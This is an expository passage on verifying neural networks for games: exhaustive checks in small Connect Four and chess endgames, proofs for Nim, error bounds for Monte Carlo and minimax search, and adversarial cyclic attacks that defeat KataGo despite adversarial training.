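In a small game, a program can compute the right value of every position, so no examiner is needed. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, checks ReLU networks this way. A language model wrote their weights from the rules of each game, without training. One network plays Connect Four on a board with four columns and five rows, where three in a row wins.

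The board has 104,399 reachable unfinished positions. A separately written solver computed whether each one is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play. The check confirms that the network's move never worsens this result for the player making it. Since a game lasts at most 20 moves, this proves that the network achieves at least the perfect-play result from every position against every opponent. The guarantee covers whole games, unlike a certificate for a single Atari action.

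When a game can go on indefinitely, a player can preserve a winning value at every move without ever winning, as with a king and a rook against a lone king. Garrido Merchán therefore also checked whether each move reduces the number of moves to checkmate. The rook network's move was legal in all 175,168 positions but reduced that number in only 7 percent of them. The network gave checkmate in 0.57 percent of 3,000 simulated games against the strongest defence.

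The Connect Four network also shows why a box is the wrong region for a board game. It corrects the mistakes of its general rules with 751 units, each of which outputs 1 at one stored position and 0 at every other position. If there are 40 binary inputs, moving each by 1/40 towards its opposite value turns the unit off. A verifier that searches a small box could therefore report a counterexample that is not a board position, even if the network plays every position correctly.

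A mathematical proof can replace the enumeration when the network's structure is simple enough. In Nim, players take objects from piles, and the winning strategy depends on the exclusive-or of the pile sizes in binary. For two bits a and b, the exclusive-or is

relu(a + b) − 2·relu(a + b − 1),

which four cases confirm. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) uses the proof assistant Lean to check networks and complete strategies for impartial games, the family that includes Nim. Its author stresses that these proofs do not show that self-play would discover such networks.

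Neither approach extends to the standard games. Connect Four on its usual seven-column, six-row board has about 10^13 reachable positions. Garrido Merchán could test a network for this game only by having it play. The network won more than 99 percent of its games against an opponent that moved at random, but lost all 800 against a program that looked four moves ahead.

### From the network to the program that searches

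AlphaZero doesn't simply play the move that its network prefers. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, in which each simulation follows moves from the current position to a new one, evaluates that position with the network, and updates the averages along the way. At each step it takes the move with the highest

Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average value found after the move so far, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. After the search, it plays the most visited move.

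We can infer little about this process from a guarantee for the current position, because the decision also depends on the positions that the search reaches, and the policy affects which positions it reaches. If a good move has a probability of 0.001 and c is 1, its bonus before the first visit is only 0.007 after 50 simulations and 0.1 after 10,000. A small error in one evaluation can also send the next simulation down a different branch and change the rest of the tree.

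Lan and colleagues measured the effect of search on KataGo with 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself:

| Simulations | Value misled, up to two stones | Policy misled, one stone | Policy misled, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 21% | 68% |

A search with 50 simulations avoided many of the network's mistakes, although the 58 percent figure represents only 11 of 19 games. With five simulations, one stone misled KataGo in every game, compared with 84 percent of games for the network alone. A bound on the network therefore does not bound the program in either direction.

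Older game programs use minimax search, which is easier to analyse. It assumes that each player picks the best move. If every evaluation at the end of a line of play is within e of the true value, then the value at the root is also within e of its true value, because taking a maximum or minimum never increases the largest error. As with the Q-values, the chosen move is then at most 2e worse than the best one.

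Averages don't have this property. Suppose the opponent has ten replies to a move, one of which refutes it. After one visit to each reply, nine wins and one loss average 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the move's true value is −1. The search corrects the average only as it visits the refutation more often.

The search code can also contain errors. In *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2025) used the program verifier Dafny to check several versions of minimax search. The versions that are hardest to analyse store earlier results in a table and reuse them, so a single answer may combine searches of different depths. For one common version, they proved that every answer matches a minimax search of some valid tree, in which each position has either all of its possible moves or none, as the argument about e also requires. They found a counterexample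 to the same claim for another published version.

These proofs take the evaluations as given. Combining them with a verified network would give a guarantee for the whole program, but only if someone could establish e for every position the search might reach. For chess and Go, that requires knowing the true values, which the network was built to avoid computing.

### Failures far from ordinary games

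The meaningless stones leave a position close to one from a real game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a different kind of failure. By playing against KataGo, its attacking program learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and then to capture the ring. This cyclic attack beats KataGo even when it searches up to 10 million positions per move. One author, a Go expert, learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

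Lan and colleagues objected to an early version of this work because the first attacker won under a scoring rule that counts dead stones as alive until someone captures them, and would have lost under ordinary scoring. The objection doesn't apply to the cyclic attack, which captures the stones.

KataGo's developer then added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new cyclic attackers still won 65 percent of their games against a network from December 2023 that searched 4,096 positions per move. After further training, another attacker won 56 percent against a network from May 2024 that searched 65,536 positions per move. The attacks succeeded less often than against the original KataGo, so the training reduced the weakness but did not remove it.

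Robustness proofs around positions from ordinary games would not have revealed this failure. The attacker plays dozens of unusual moves to reach its positions, so they lie far outside any set formed by adding one or two stones to an ordinary position. A robustness proof around a position containing the ring might even succeed, because the network could give the same wrong value to every similar position.

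A more useful property would describe the ring itself, by fixing the stones that form it and letting the rest of the board vary. With 200 free points, each empty, black or white, there are 3^200 combinations (about 3 × 10^95), so the verifier would need relaxations. The correct value varies across these boards because the winner also depends on the rest of the position. KataGo has another output that predicts who will own each point, and a property could require that output not to mark a ring as safe when the opponent can capture it at once.

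Whoever writes the property would still have to know which pattern to describe. The ring that beat the May 2024 network was larger and more oblong than the one in the original attack, so a property written for that attack might not have covered it.
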